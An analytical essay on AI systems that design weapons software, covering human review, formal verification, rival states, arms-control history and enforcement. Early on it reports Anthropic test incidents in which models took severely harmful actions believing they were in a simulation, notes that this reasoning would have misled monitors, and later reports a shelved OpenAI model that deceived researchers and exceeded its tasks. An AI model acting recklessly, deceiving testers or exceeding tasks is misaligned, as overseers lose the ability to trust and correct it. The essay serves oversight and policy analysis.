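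In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had found a fourth incident and changed its mind, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, but they still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5.

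None of this shows that a model would put a dangerous flaw in a weapon. The models' task was to attack, they ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The incidents are more relevant to weapons testing. An agent that designs a drone also works mostly in simulation, and if someone connected it to real hardware by mistake, it might treat a live launch as another simulated one. Engineers would still need to physically disconnect the hardware, even if they had told the agent that it was in a simulation.

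The incidents also show a risk in relying on an AI system's explanation of its own work. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the attacks. Monitors designed to block escapes from a test environment did so reliably. But in the Mythos 5 case, the model's argument that it was in a simulation would have led monitors that read its written reasoning to miss the attack. People who review weapons code should examine the code and test results before they read the agent's explanation.

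Nobody noticed the attacks as they happened, although the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One person spending half an hour on each of the 141,006 runs would need about 35 working years. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is an alternative to having people read all the code. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody ran, the proof covers every case the specification describes. If engineers prove that a drone's software never arms the warhead until the drone's position reading is at least 200 metres from the launch point, no combination of inputs can make the software break that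 rule, even if a saboteur has hidden a trigger in the code.

Proofs can also reveal flaws that ordinary tools miss. In *Broken by Default*, the widely used security scanner CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved.

But a proof relies on assumptions about the computer, the sensors and any unproven software around the program. If a false satellite signal shifts the drone's position reading by 300 metres, the drone could arm beside its own troops without breaking the rule. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from faulty assumptions about the software, specifications and tools around the proven parts.

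A wrong specification leaves even more room for error. If it requires the drone to fly to whatever object the tracker reports, the proof will still hold when the tracker mistakenly switches from a tank to the ambulance beside it. Nobody knows how to define an ambulance mathematically as a pattern of pixels, so proofs help little with recognising targets. An agent could also satisfy a careless specification with useless software. For instance, software that never releases a weapon obeys a rule against releasing one in a protected area.

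DARPA showed that formal verification could protect real aircraft from hackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, which began in 2012, rebuilt important software on a small quadcopter and on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a crew. In 2015 a team of friendly hackers had six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer system but couldn't take over its flight controls. The engineers had proved properties of only selected parts, and the exercise tested security, not whether the helicopter would choose the right target.

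Such proofs remained rare because they took so much labour. Little Bird used seL4, a verified kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart) of roughly 9,000 lines. The kernel's original proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines.

AI could make proofs much cheaper. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 44 percent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, a stricter proof system. Newer models almost certainly do better, but most of the programs in the benchmark were much smaller than a drone's guidance software.

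A proof checker is also less likely than an AI reviewer to share the author's blind spots. It mechanically checks each step, so a polished but wrong proof fails. The weak point is the specification. If the agent writes that too, it can repeat its own misreading of the requirements, as it can when it writes tests.

People therefore still need to review the specification, but this may take much less time than reviewing the code. Suppose engineers revise the specification five times a day, and all 1,000 daily code changes have to meet it. Reviewing each revision for two hours would take ten hours a day, instead of the 500 needed to review the code changes. Engineers would still need to test and review the target-recognition software separately.

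## Whether rivals go ahead regardless, and whether past restraint held

Even if proofs and AI reviewers greatly reduced the work of human review, people who make the argument from rival states would still expect those states to skip it. That factual claim can be tested against what the United States, China and Russia are doing now and what states did when earlier agreements limited other weapons.

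Most reporting on "AI weapons" concerns drones that choose their own targets rather than AI that designs weapons, so the evidence about current conduct is easy to misread.

### What the three powers are doing in late 2026

The United States has the clearest public policy on AI that designs. Its September 2026 instruction on mission software directs Pentagon organisations to use AI to automate software development, and the Department of War says one aim of the policy is to "maximize lethality in an era of software-defined warfare". Besides human approval of safety-critical changes, the instruction requires training for development teams in the flaws common in AI-written code, according to Harper, and bars them from putting non-public code or schematics into AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved. At the naval weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, the software lead told GovCIO Media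 that developers use OpenAI's models inside the centre's own network and have the final say on every suggestion. These are written rules and one manager's account, so they don't show how closely anyone reads the code.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that sets a timetable for a new headquarters to run the US military's scattered drone efforts. The Pentagon must nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October. The published details don't cover who will write or check the drones' software. The command could still affect review, because its organisers want it to have buying powers like those of a military service. If one organisation sets the requirements, buys the drones and flies them, fewer outsiders can object to a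 bad design.

Hacking is harder to classify as either design or use. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the US military seeking autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. Such an agent may well write or adapt its tools during an attack, in which case an officer could approve the mission but nobody could review that code beforehand.

China's official position comes close to a rule on design. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. One was the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect, which would amount to redesigning itself. But the definition also requires that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, so it excludes almost every weapon an army would want to buy. It also leaves out AI agents that rewrite a drone's software between flights.

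AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Many describe distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could handle sensitive military code inside closed networks. Such a model could equally help engineers review software or help an agent rewrite it. Two other projects concern operational autonomy. One shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help with targeting after losing their radio link, and the other ran target recognition on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations.

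The most direct claim about official Chinese design work comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises their finding that the Chinese military has explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents. "Explored" could mean anything from a trial to routine use. The committees' chairmen want Washington to restrict Chinese models further, which gives them a reason to stress military uses.

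Chinese officers hear warnings about AI as well as calls to move quickly. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* described models altering facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat". An agent that reports test results to a program manager would be dangerous if it altered them in the same way.

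Russia's best-documented activity concerns target selection. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian investigators think an operator sets a course towards somewhere like a petrol station, and the drone picks out a propane tank there. They say Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May. Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets.

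None of this shows who wrote the drones' code. The public evidence of AI design in Russia comes from two of Anthropic's misuse cases, the freelancers' drone swarm and the hackers' self-rebuilding malware. The hackers are the closest case on record to a rival state's team that has stopped reviewing each change, though only for espionage tools.

| | AI that designs | Weapons that choose targets |
|---|---|---|
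| **United States** | Policy encourages AI-written code, but a person must approve safety-critical changes | A new command is to speed up the fielding of autonomous drones |
| **China** | Reported trials of models for military software development, with no known public rule on review | Research on target recognition for drones, ships and uncrewed submarines |
| **Russia** | Freelance swarm software and self-rebuilding malware, with no known public rule on review | Apparent combat tests in Zaporizhzhia |

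Rivals are plainly using AI to help write military software, as the argument from rival states claims. But nobody has publicly shown that any state fields guidance software that no person has reviewed. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders could not tell such software from software that people had reviewed.

The claim that rivals would go ahead regardless is harder to defend, because China and Russia get some of their capability from American products and so aren't acting independently of American choices. Chinese researchers distilled American models, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia doesn't sell the drone's computer in Russia, although resale markets supply it. These examples also show how poorly American controls work. China now makes strong models too, and would probably need American ones less each year.

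### Four earlier attempts at restraint

No government has offered to limit the use of AI to design weapons or military software, so rivals' present conduct can't show how they would respond to such an offer. Past agreements are the next best evidence. For each one, it helps to ask how useful the weapon was, whether other states could detect cheating, and who complied.

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons. Some also feared that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a worry similar to today's about AI and the spread of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, making and stockpiling biological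 weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Cheating was easy to hide because laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the program existed but couldn't prove its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

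The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical case for the rival argument, since the main rival cheated massively while the United States, as far as anyone has shown, stopped. But it supports only part of the argument. The Soviet Union never gained a visible military or political advantage from the program, and most of the people it is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. American restraint didn't stop the Soviet program, but it doesn't seem to have deprived the United States of anything it needed.

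The Soviet scientists may also have been responding to what they believed the United States was doing. Ken Alibek, who had been deputy head of the program's main organisation, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons program. A defector's memoir needs some caution, but if Alibek is right, the trouble was partly that the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped.

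In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes kilometres away, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could also blind people. That October, the Pentagon cancelled its weapon and states adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. About 110 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

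The ban on blinding lasers has largely held. Despite scattered allegations, no army has openly fielded them or used them on a large scale. Outsiders would struggle to spot a secret program, because armies legally use other lasers to measure distances, dazzle drivers and damage sensors. They would be more likely to notice the weapons being used, because doctors would see soldiers with burned retinas.

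Defenders of restraint like this case because states gave up a weapon that was nearly ready. People who make the rival argument can answer that the weapon had little military value. Fog and goggles make a laser less effective, and a soldier who can aim one at an enemy's eyes can generally shoot the enemy instead. Both sides have a point, since two large militaries found the weapon useful enough to develop but neither valued it enough to fight for it in the negotiations.

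Anti-personnel mines are cheap and slow down infantry. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty that bans them, though the United States, Russia and China never did. Members have together destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Compliance was easier to check than with biological weapons, because states report their stocks each year and mines that a member lays tend to be found later.

Restraint still spread beyond the treaty's members. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and between the 1991 Gulf War and the war in Ukraine the United States is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. This counts against the premise that one state's restraint does not affect what others do. Russia is the obvious exception, as it has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine.

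Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they said that they could not safely rule out a weapon that Russia uses freely. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for this. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

The five withdrawals fit the argument from rival states, but they also show that restraint can be reversed, which supporters of the argument tend to overlook. The treaty had lasted more than 25 years, and more than a decade for Finland and Poland, yet it did not leave the five countries defenceless when they decided to leave. They gave six months' notice and can now make or buy mines again. A state that keeps human review until its situation changes could drop it in much less than six months.

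**Nuclear launch decisions.** In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding, neither country can inspect the other's command system, and Russia did not join it. There is no public evidence that either country has broken it, but neither had shown much sign of wanting to hand the decision to a machine, since a country with missiles hidden on submarines can retaliate even if it takes its time. Two years without a known breach are too few to call the agreement a success, although it shows that the two rivals can agree on something about military AI.

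| Limit | How useful the weapon seemed | Could others see cheating? | Who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low to the United States, high to Soviet planners | Hardly at all | Most states, but not the Soviet Union |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest, with good substitutes | Use yes, development hardly | Apparently all the major militaries |
| Landmines, 1997 | High for states that fear a land invasion | Mostly | Most members, until five left openly |
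| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Low for states with secure missiles | No | Apparently both, but nothing has tested them |

### What separated the limits that held

How useful each government thought a weapon was explains these outcomes better than the ease of detecting cheating does by itself. The laser ban has held even though a secret program would be hard to find. Lasers had good substitutes, so nobody had much reason to cheat. Cheating on the mine ban was fairly easy to see, but the treaty still lost members. The Baltic states left when an invasion began to look possible, although mines had hardly changed. Two governments judged similar biological weapons differently, and each acted on its own judgment.

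How states abandoned restraint seems to have depended on whether they could hide what they were doing. Finland could hardly have laid a minefield along its border in secret, so it announced that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which gave its neighbours time to react. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated for almost two decades, because it could hide its laboratories.

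Four cases can't establish a rule. Hindsight may also mislead, since people readily call a weapon useless once armies have given it up. The developers of blinding lasers would not have called them useless before 1995.

### Which case unreviewed AI design resembles

The advantage of skipping human review depends on how much the time saved matters. When a drone's design stays useful for months, a short review does little harm, and states should be able to give up unreviewed design about as easily as they gave up blinding lasers. If the enemy can counter each design within days, a country at war may come to see the limit as too dangerous to keep, as Finland did with the mine ban. A rule on review could therefore hold for years in peacetime and break down in the first months of a war.

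Unreviewed design is closest to biological weapons in how hard it is to detect, and is probably even harder. The Soviet biological weapons program needed factories, test sites and a large staff, any of whom might defect. A defence ministry can stop reviewing code by telling a few dozen engineers to approve whatever the AI agents submit, and it could even leave the official review rule in force.

The comparison with biological weapons suggests that a mutual promise to keep human review would be fragile if nobody could check it. A rival that thought unreviewed design was valuable could break the promise for years. An honest state might also be unable to prove that it was complying, which would be just as damaging because each side might then assume the other was cheating, as Alibek's colleagues apparently did.

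A state that keeps review for its own safety is in a different position, closer to that of the nuclear powers in 2024. It doesn't want its drones to hit its own troops or a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But governments don't always act on this interest. The Soviet program continued for more than a decade after it had killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk. Secrecy lets officials hide such failures from the people who would demand a change.

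A treaty could also name landmines and lasers as the objects it banned. An AI-designed drone is often the same object as a human-designed one, and a rule would forbid skipping human review of the design. None of the four cases tested that kind of rule, so the comparison is limited.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies make a similar argument, that if one supplier refuses military work, another will accept it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this claim in 2026.

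Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of the later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither limit covered AI that designs weapons. A team could have kept to both and still had Claude write guidance software that nobody read, so long as a pilot chose each target. The dispute provides evidence about whether a company's restraint can survive, but very little about human review.

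In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

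Competitors took the work. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. This seems to strongly support the view that refusing is pointless.

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Its limit on autonomous weapons was weaker than Anthropic's because it relied on existing law and Pentagon policy. Still, OpenAI felt it had to promise something similar when it took the work. This is an example of Glover's side effects, since Anthropic didn't stop the work but probably affected the terms on which others did it.

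The government also helped to make the prediction come true. If Claude had been easy to replace, the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought something else. Instead it used a power meant for suppliers that endanger military systems, which made refusing riskier for every other company. The government's supporters reasonably reply that an army can't rely in wartime on software whose maker may object to how the army uses it, and that elected governments should decide which lawful weapons to use. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for keeping contractors from using Claude in defence work unrelated to either prohibited use.

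Courts have split over whether the government's response was lawful, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under one power "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other power by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk.

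Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Unless the court reverses its ruling or a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law.

For weapons design, the main effect of "any lawful use" contracts may be that fewer people can say no. A supplier's terms of use serve as a kind of review outside the military, and these contracts remove it. Oversight then depends more on the Pentagon's own rule on human approval.

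### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a product despite competition. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

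OpenAI did this in the middle of a race. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. If the strong form of the rival argument held for companies, OpenAI should have shipped the model and fixed it later.

The decision resembles how a working review point would operate in a weapons program, in that people examined the product, found behaviour they didn't want and had the power to stop it. The faults also matter for design, since an agent that deceives its testers is badly suited to writing guidance code.

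But shelving the model only delayed the capability by a few weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had an unusually direct interest in caution, since customers who pay for an agent don't want one that lies to them or opens applications without permission. Outsiders can't check how bad the shelved model was, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a competitor had just overtaken it. OpenAI could wait fairly easily because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. A general whose drones keep failing against new jamming would find the same delay much harder to accept.

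## Whether a human-review rule could be written, checked and enforced

OpenAI could shelve a model because people inside the company had the authority to stop its release. A law or treaty on weapons design would have to create that authority in many offices and workshops, and its drafters would have to decide what counts as review. The rule below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

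> Before anyone loads new or changed software onto a weapon, a qualified engineer who did not direct the work must read the change and sign a record that identifies the exact version. This applies only to changes that could affect where the weapon goes, what it attacks or when its warhead arms. In an armed conflict, a named commander may load an unreviewed change for up to 72 hours to counter a new enemy measure, but not a change to target selection or arming.

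The rule deliberately doesn't mention AI. If it applied only to AI-written code, an engineer could edit two lines of an agent's work and call the result their own. Covering every author should add little work, because a second engineer normally reads human-written changes. The Pentagon's September 2026 rule covers only AI-generated changes, so it relies on programmers to be honest about who wrote what.

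### An overnight update

Suppose drone crews report at ten in the evening that a new jammer is causing errors in their drones' position estimates. By five in the morning, AI agents have produced a new version of the software that passes every simulated flight. It contains 40 changes, and the crews want it by six.

Eleven of the changes alter the position estimator or the steering code, so they clearly need review. Another 28 affect only logs, displays and test files. The last one tidies up a shared function that converts clock readings. The agents have labelled it as having no effect on flight, but the position estimator uses that function. The Patriot at Dhahran failed because of an error in its timekeeping code, which few people would have called guidance software. The rule should therefore base review on which parts of the program use the changed code, not on the author's label. Software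 can trace those uses automatically.

Twelve changes at half an hour each take six hours to read. Starting at five, three engineers could finish by seven, an hour late, while one engineer would finish at eleven. The delay depends more on how many reviewers the program employs at night than on the rule.

If the update included a retrained network for recognising vehicles, it would be useless for the engineer to read the changes to the network, which would be millions of altered numbers. The rule would need a separate requirement for networks, perhaps that the engineer examine the new training data and test results.

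A qualified reviewer has to know this drone's guidance software and be able to reject a change without risking their job. It would be better to test reviewers by planting known flaws in copies of the code, and to approve only engineers who find enough of them, than to accept anyone with the right certificate. The rule's drafters will be tempted to rely on certificates because a small firm may have only two or three qualified reviewers.

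The record should name the reviewer and the AI models involved, and include the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. Before seeing the test results, the reviewer could also write down what the drone will do in two difficult situations, such as losing its target behind smoke. If the drone behaves differently in the simulator, the reviewer probably didn't understand the change.

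A commander might use the wartime exemption to load the update at six, since it counters new jamming and doesn't change target selection. But a drone that must stay inside a marked area relies on its position estimate to do so, and an error in that estimate could still lead it to attack the wrong people. The 72-hour limit is also weak. If agents produce a new version every two days and each version restarts the 72 hours, the drone could run unreviewed code for an entire war. Drafters could count the 72 hours from the first unreviewed change and forbid a second exemption until reviewers have caught up.

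Approval can become a formality even if nobody intends to cheat. A reviewer who holds up an update knows that crews are losing drones in the meantime, while the flaw they are looking for may not exist. After a month of good updates, the reviewer starts with the agents' summary, and after two months reads nothing else. The signed records look the same throughout. Managers could watch for reviewers who spend as long on five lines of code as on 500, or who have stopped rejecting anything. A lack of rejections might only mean that the agents have improved, but managers could plant flaws in some updates to help them tell whether reviewers are still checking.

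### Checking review from outside

A rival state would find any of this much harder to check, because review happens inside an office and leaves no trace in the weapon. A 1987 nuclear treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A reviewed drone and an unreviewed one can carry identical code, so inspectors could not tell them apart with any instrument, even with full access to the software.

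Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research because existing methods depend on physical measurements. They want states to agree on which components inspectors may see, such as code, training data and logs, and on how to protect secrets during inspections. They also propose research into monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI.

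Their main concern is how military AI behaves, for example whether it escalates a crisis or deceives its operators. Monitoring computing power would do little to verify human review, since an engineer reading code uses almost none. Their proposal to share logs is more useful here, because a log can at least record who approved what and when.

A state could require human reviewers to sign each version of its weapons software they approve, then give rivals the digital fingerprints of those versions without revealing any code. If a rival recovered a drone with readable software, it could compute the software's fingerprint and check it against the list. A missing fingerprint would suggest that the state had fielded a version outside the system, although the rival could also have tampered with the evidence. The state could easily cheat by having a program sign every version automatically, which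 would produce valid signatures for code that nobody had read.

A government's own auditors can compare a contractor's approvals with its reviewers' working hours and slip planted flaws into the review queue. If a careful reviewer catches 70 percent of such flaws, the chance of catching three or fewer out of ten is only about 1 percent, so a short test could expose someone who signs without reading. But a contractor could pass the test without human review by running an AI checker over the queue and having its engineers report what the checker found, though this may still make the product safer. The auditors also have to remove every planted flaw before release.

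A foreign inspector could pick signed changes at random and ask the engineers who approved them to explain them on the spot. If one in ten approvals had been given without real review, 30 picks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such approval. But the inspector would also have to recognise it, and if the chance of recognising each one were only one in ten, the chance of catching any would fall to 26 percent. The state could coach its engineers, and an honest engineer might have forgotten a change from six months ago.

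Few governments would accept such visits anyway. At UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye said the text under discussion should not require anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the UN transcript.

**Exchanges of procedures.** States could tell each other how they review weapons software and how many people do it. A state could hand over rules it doesn't follow, but the numbers would still be useful. If a ministry reported 1,000 changes a day that needed review and 20 reviewers, it would be admitting that most went unread, because 20 people spending half an hour on each change can read only about 320 a day. A dishonest ministry would have to invent better numbers and keep them consistent with its budgets, its job advertisements and what former staff say.

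Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and that exchanges of this kind hold more immediate promise. They acknowledge the objection that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy. They also suggest that states may want their adversaries to keep humans in control, which would give a government a reason to help a rival improve its code review.

Together, these measures would make a large fraud harder to sustain, because many people would have to keep false records consistent for years. They would help less if a state's engineers gradually stopped reading the work they were supposed to review, because the lapse might not be deliberate.

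### Four ways to enforce restraint

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| National procurement rules | A state's own forces and the contractors it pays | Foreign militaries, armed groups, and programs with an exemption or waiver |
| AI providers' policies, classifiers and bans | Users of a company's hosted models in any country | People who run models themselves, and customers whose contracts allow the work |
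| Export controls | Companies under a state's authority and the foreign buyers who depend on them | Users of published models, and buyers who go through third countries |
| International agreements | Governments that join | Armed groups, non-members, and members that cheat secretly |

Procurement rules and international agreements can require a person to review a design. AI providers and export officials can do little except deny people the tools, so they are better able to slow the spread of weapons than to improve how a ministry checks its own weapons.

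Procurement is the most direct way to enforce the rule. A briefing by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and other checks on autonomous weapons (listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2026). A ministry could write the sample rule into its contracts and refuse to pay for unreviewed software. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly bills for reviews nobody carried out could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive part of the money. But a government can waive its own rules, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has the power to do so.

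AI providers can restrict users whom no defence ministry controls, including the weapons cell in Yemen. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons design, and the company recently introduced classifiers (AI systems that sort conversations) to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. It hasn't published their detection rates, but it has published results for a similar classifier it built with the US nuclear security agency. Anthropic reports that the nuclear classifier caught 94.8 percent of concerning prompts and flagged no harmless ones in a test on hundreds of artificial prompts.

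That test was easier than real use, where almost all conversations are harmless. The classifier's overall accuracy of 96.2 percent implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless prompts could still make no mistakes on 80. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system that looked at several flagged conversations together correctly cleared them.

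Guidance software is probably harder to classify than nuclear physics, because code that steers an attack drone can closely resemble code that steers a delivery drone. Users can also hide their purpose. Anthropic says people in its weapons software cases spread their work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole project. In the Russian procurement case, each request looked ordinary by itself.

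Account bans don't always last. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold access to its models, and the operator returned within days. The platform also took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. A ban works much better if other companies enforce similar rules, which is one reason Anthropic shares what it learns with them.

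Export controls on missiles traditionally cover hardware, software and technical data such as drawings and test results. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries, reserves its strictest limits for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A small attack drone falls far below that threshold. Buyers also find ways around such controls. The Moscow procurement manager used Claude to look for companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European goods, and told his director in writing that the aim was to evade European trade controls.

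Export controls work best when someone who has a design tries to send it to someone who doesn't. If an agent writes new guidance code on the buyer's own computer, no design crosses a border, so a government would have to control the model instead.

The United States has shown that it can restrict access to models that run on a company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

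This is strong evidence that a state can restrict a leading developer. A government with this much leverage could bar developers from doing weapons work for unapproved customers. It could also press them to accept such work for its own military, as the Pentagon tried with Anthropic.

Nobody has similar control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For now, the best hosted models are much better at some tasks, such as hitting a parked vehicle in Anthropic's tests. But the open-weight Kimi K3 came fairly close to them when it only had to drop weights on a stationary target.

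Controls on hosted models can delay the spread of weapons-design ability while open-weight models lag behind them. To extend that delay, governments would have to persuade developers not to publish models that are good at writing weapons software. The US government can't do that alone, because Kimi K3's developer is Chinese.

### Where the talks stand

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined and which contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a set of elements for a possible agreement on these weapons.

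The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states must take its prohibitions and requirements into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons. It also calls on states to review the legality of modifications that significantly change how a weapon finds and attacks targets, and to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. But it doesn't address who or what designed the weapon, or require anyone to read the code.

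The text became weaker in some respects before the experts adopted it. In the transcript of the 3 September session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the Dutch chair says he removed a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would dilute existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their reaching the wrong hands, the issues most relevant to proliferation.

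The chair made another change that matters more for human review. He said that understanding was "difficult to ensure", so the text would instead ensure that a weapon's use and effects can be understood. Read literally, the new wording could allow a weapon that nobody has examined, as long as somebody could have examined it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but gave states enough to begin negotiating. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

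Major powers disagreed about what should follow. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the next week, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. China supported further rules for emerging technologies if members agreed to them by consensus. Austria argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

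The review conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Accounts differ on who stopped the proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Russia did, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

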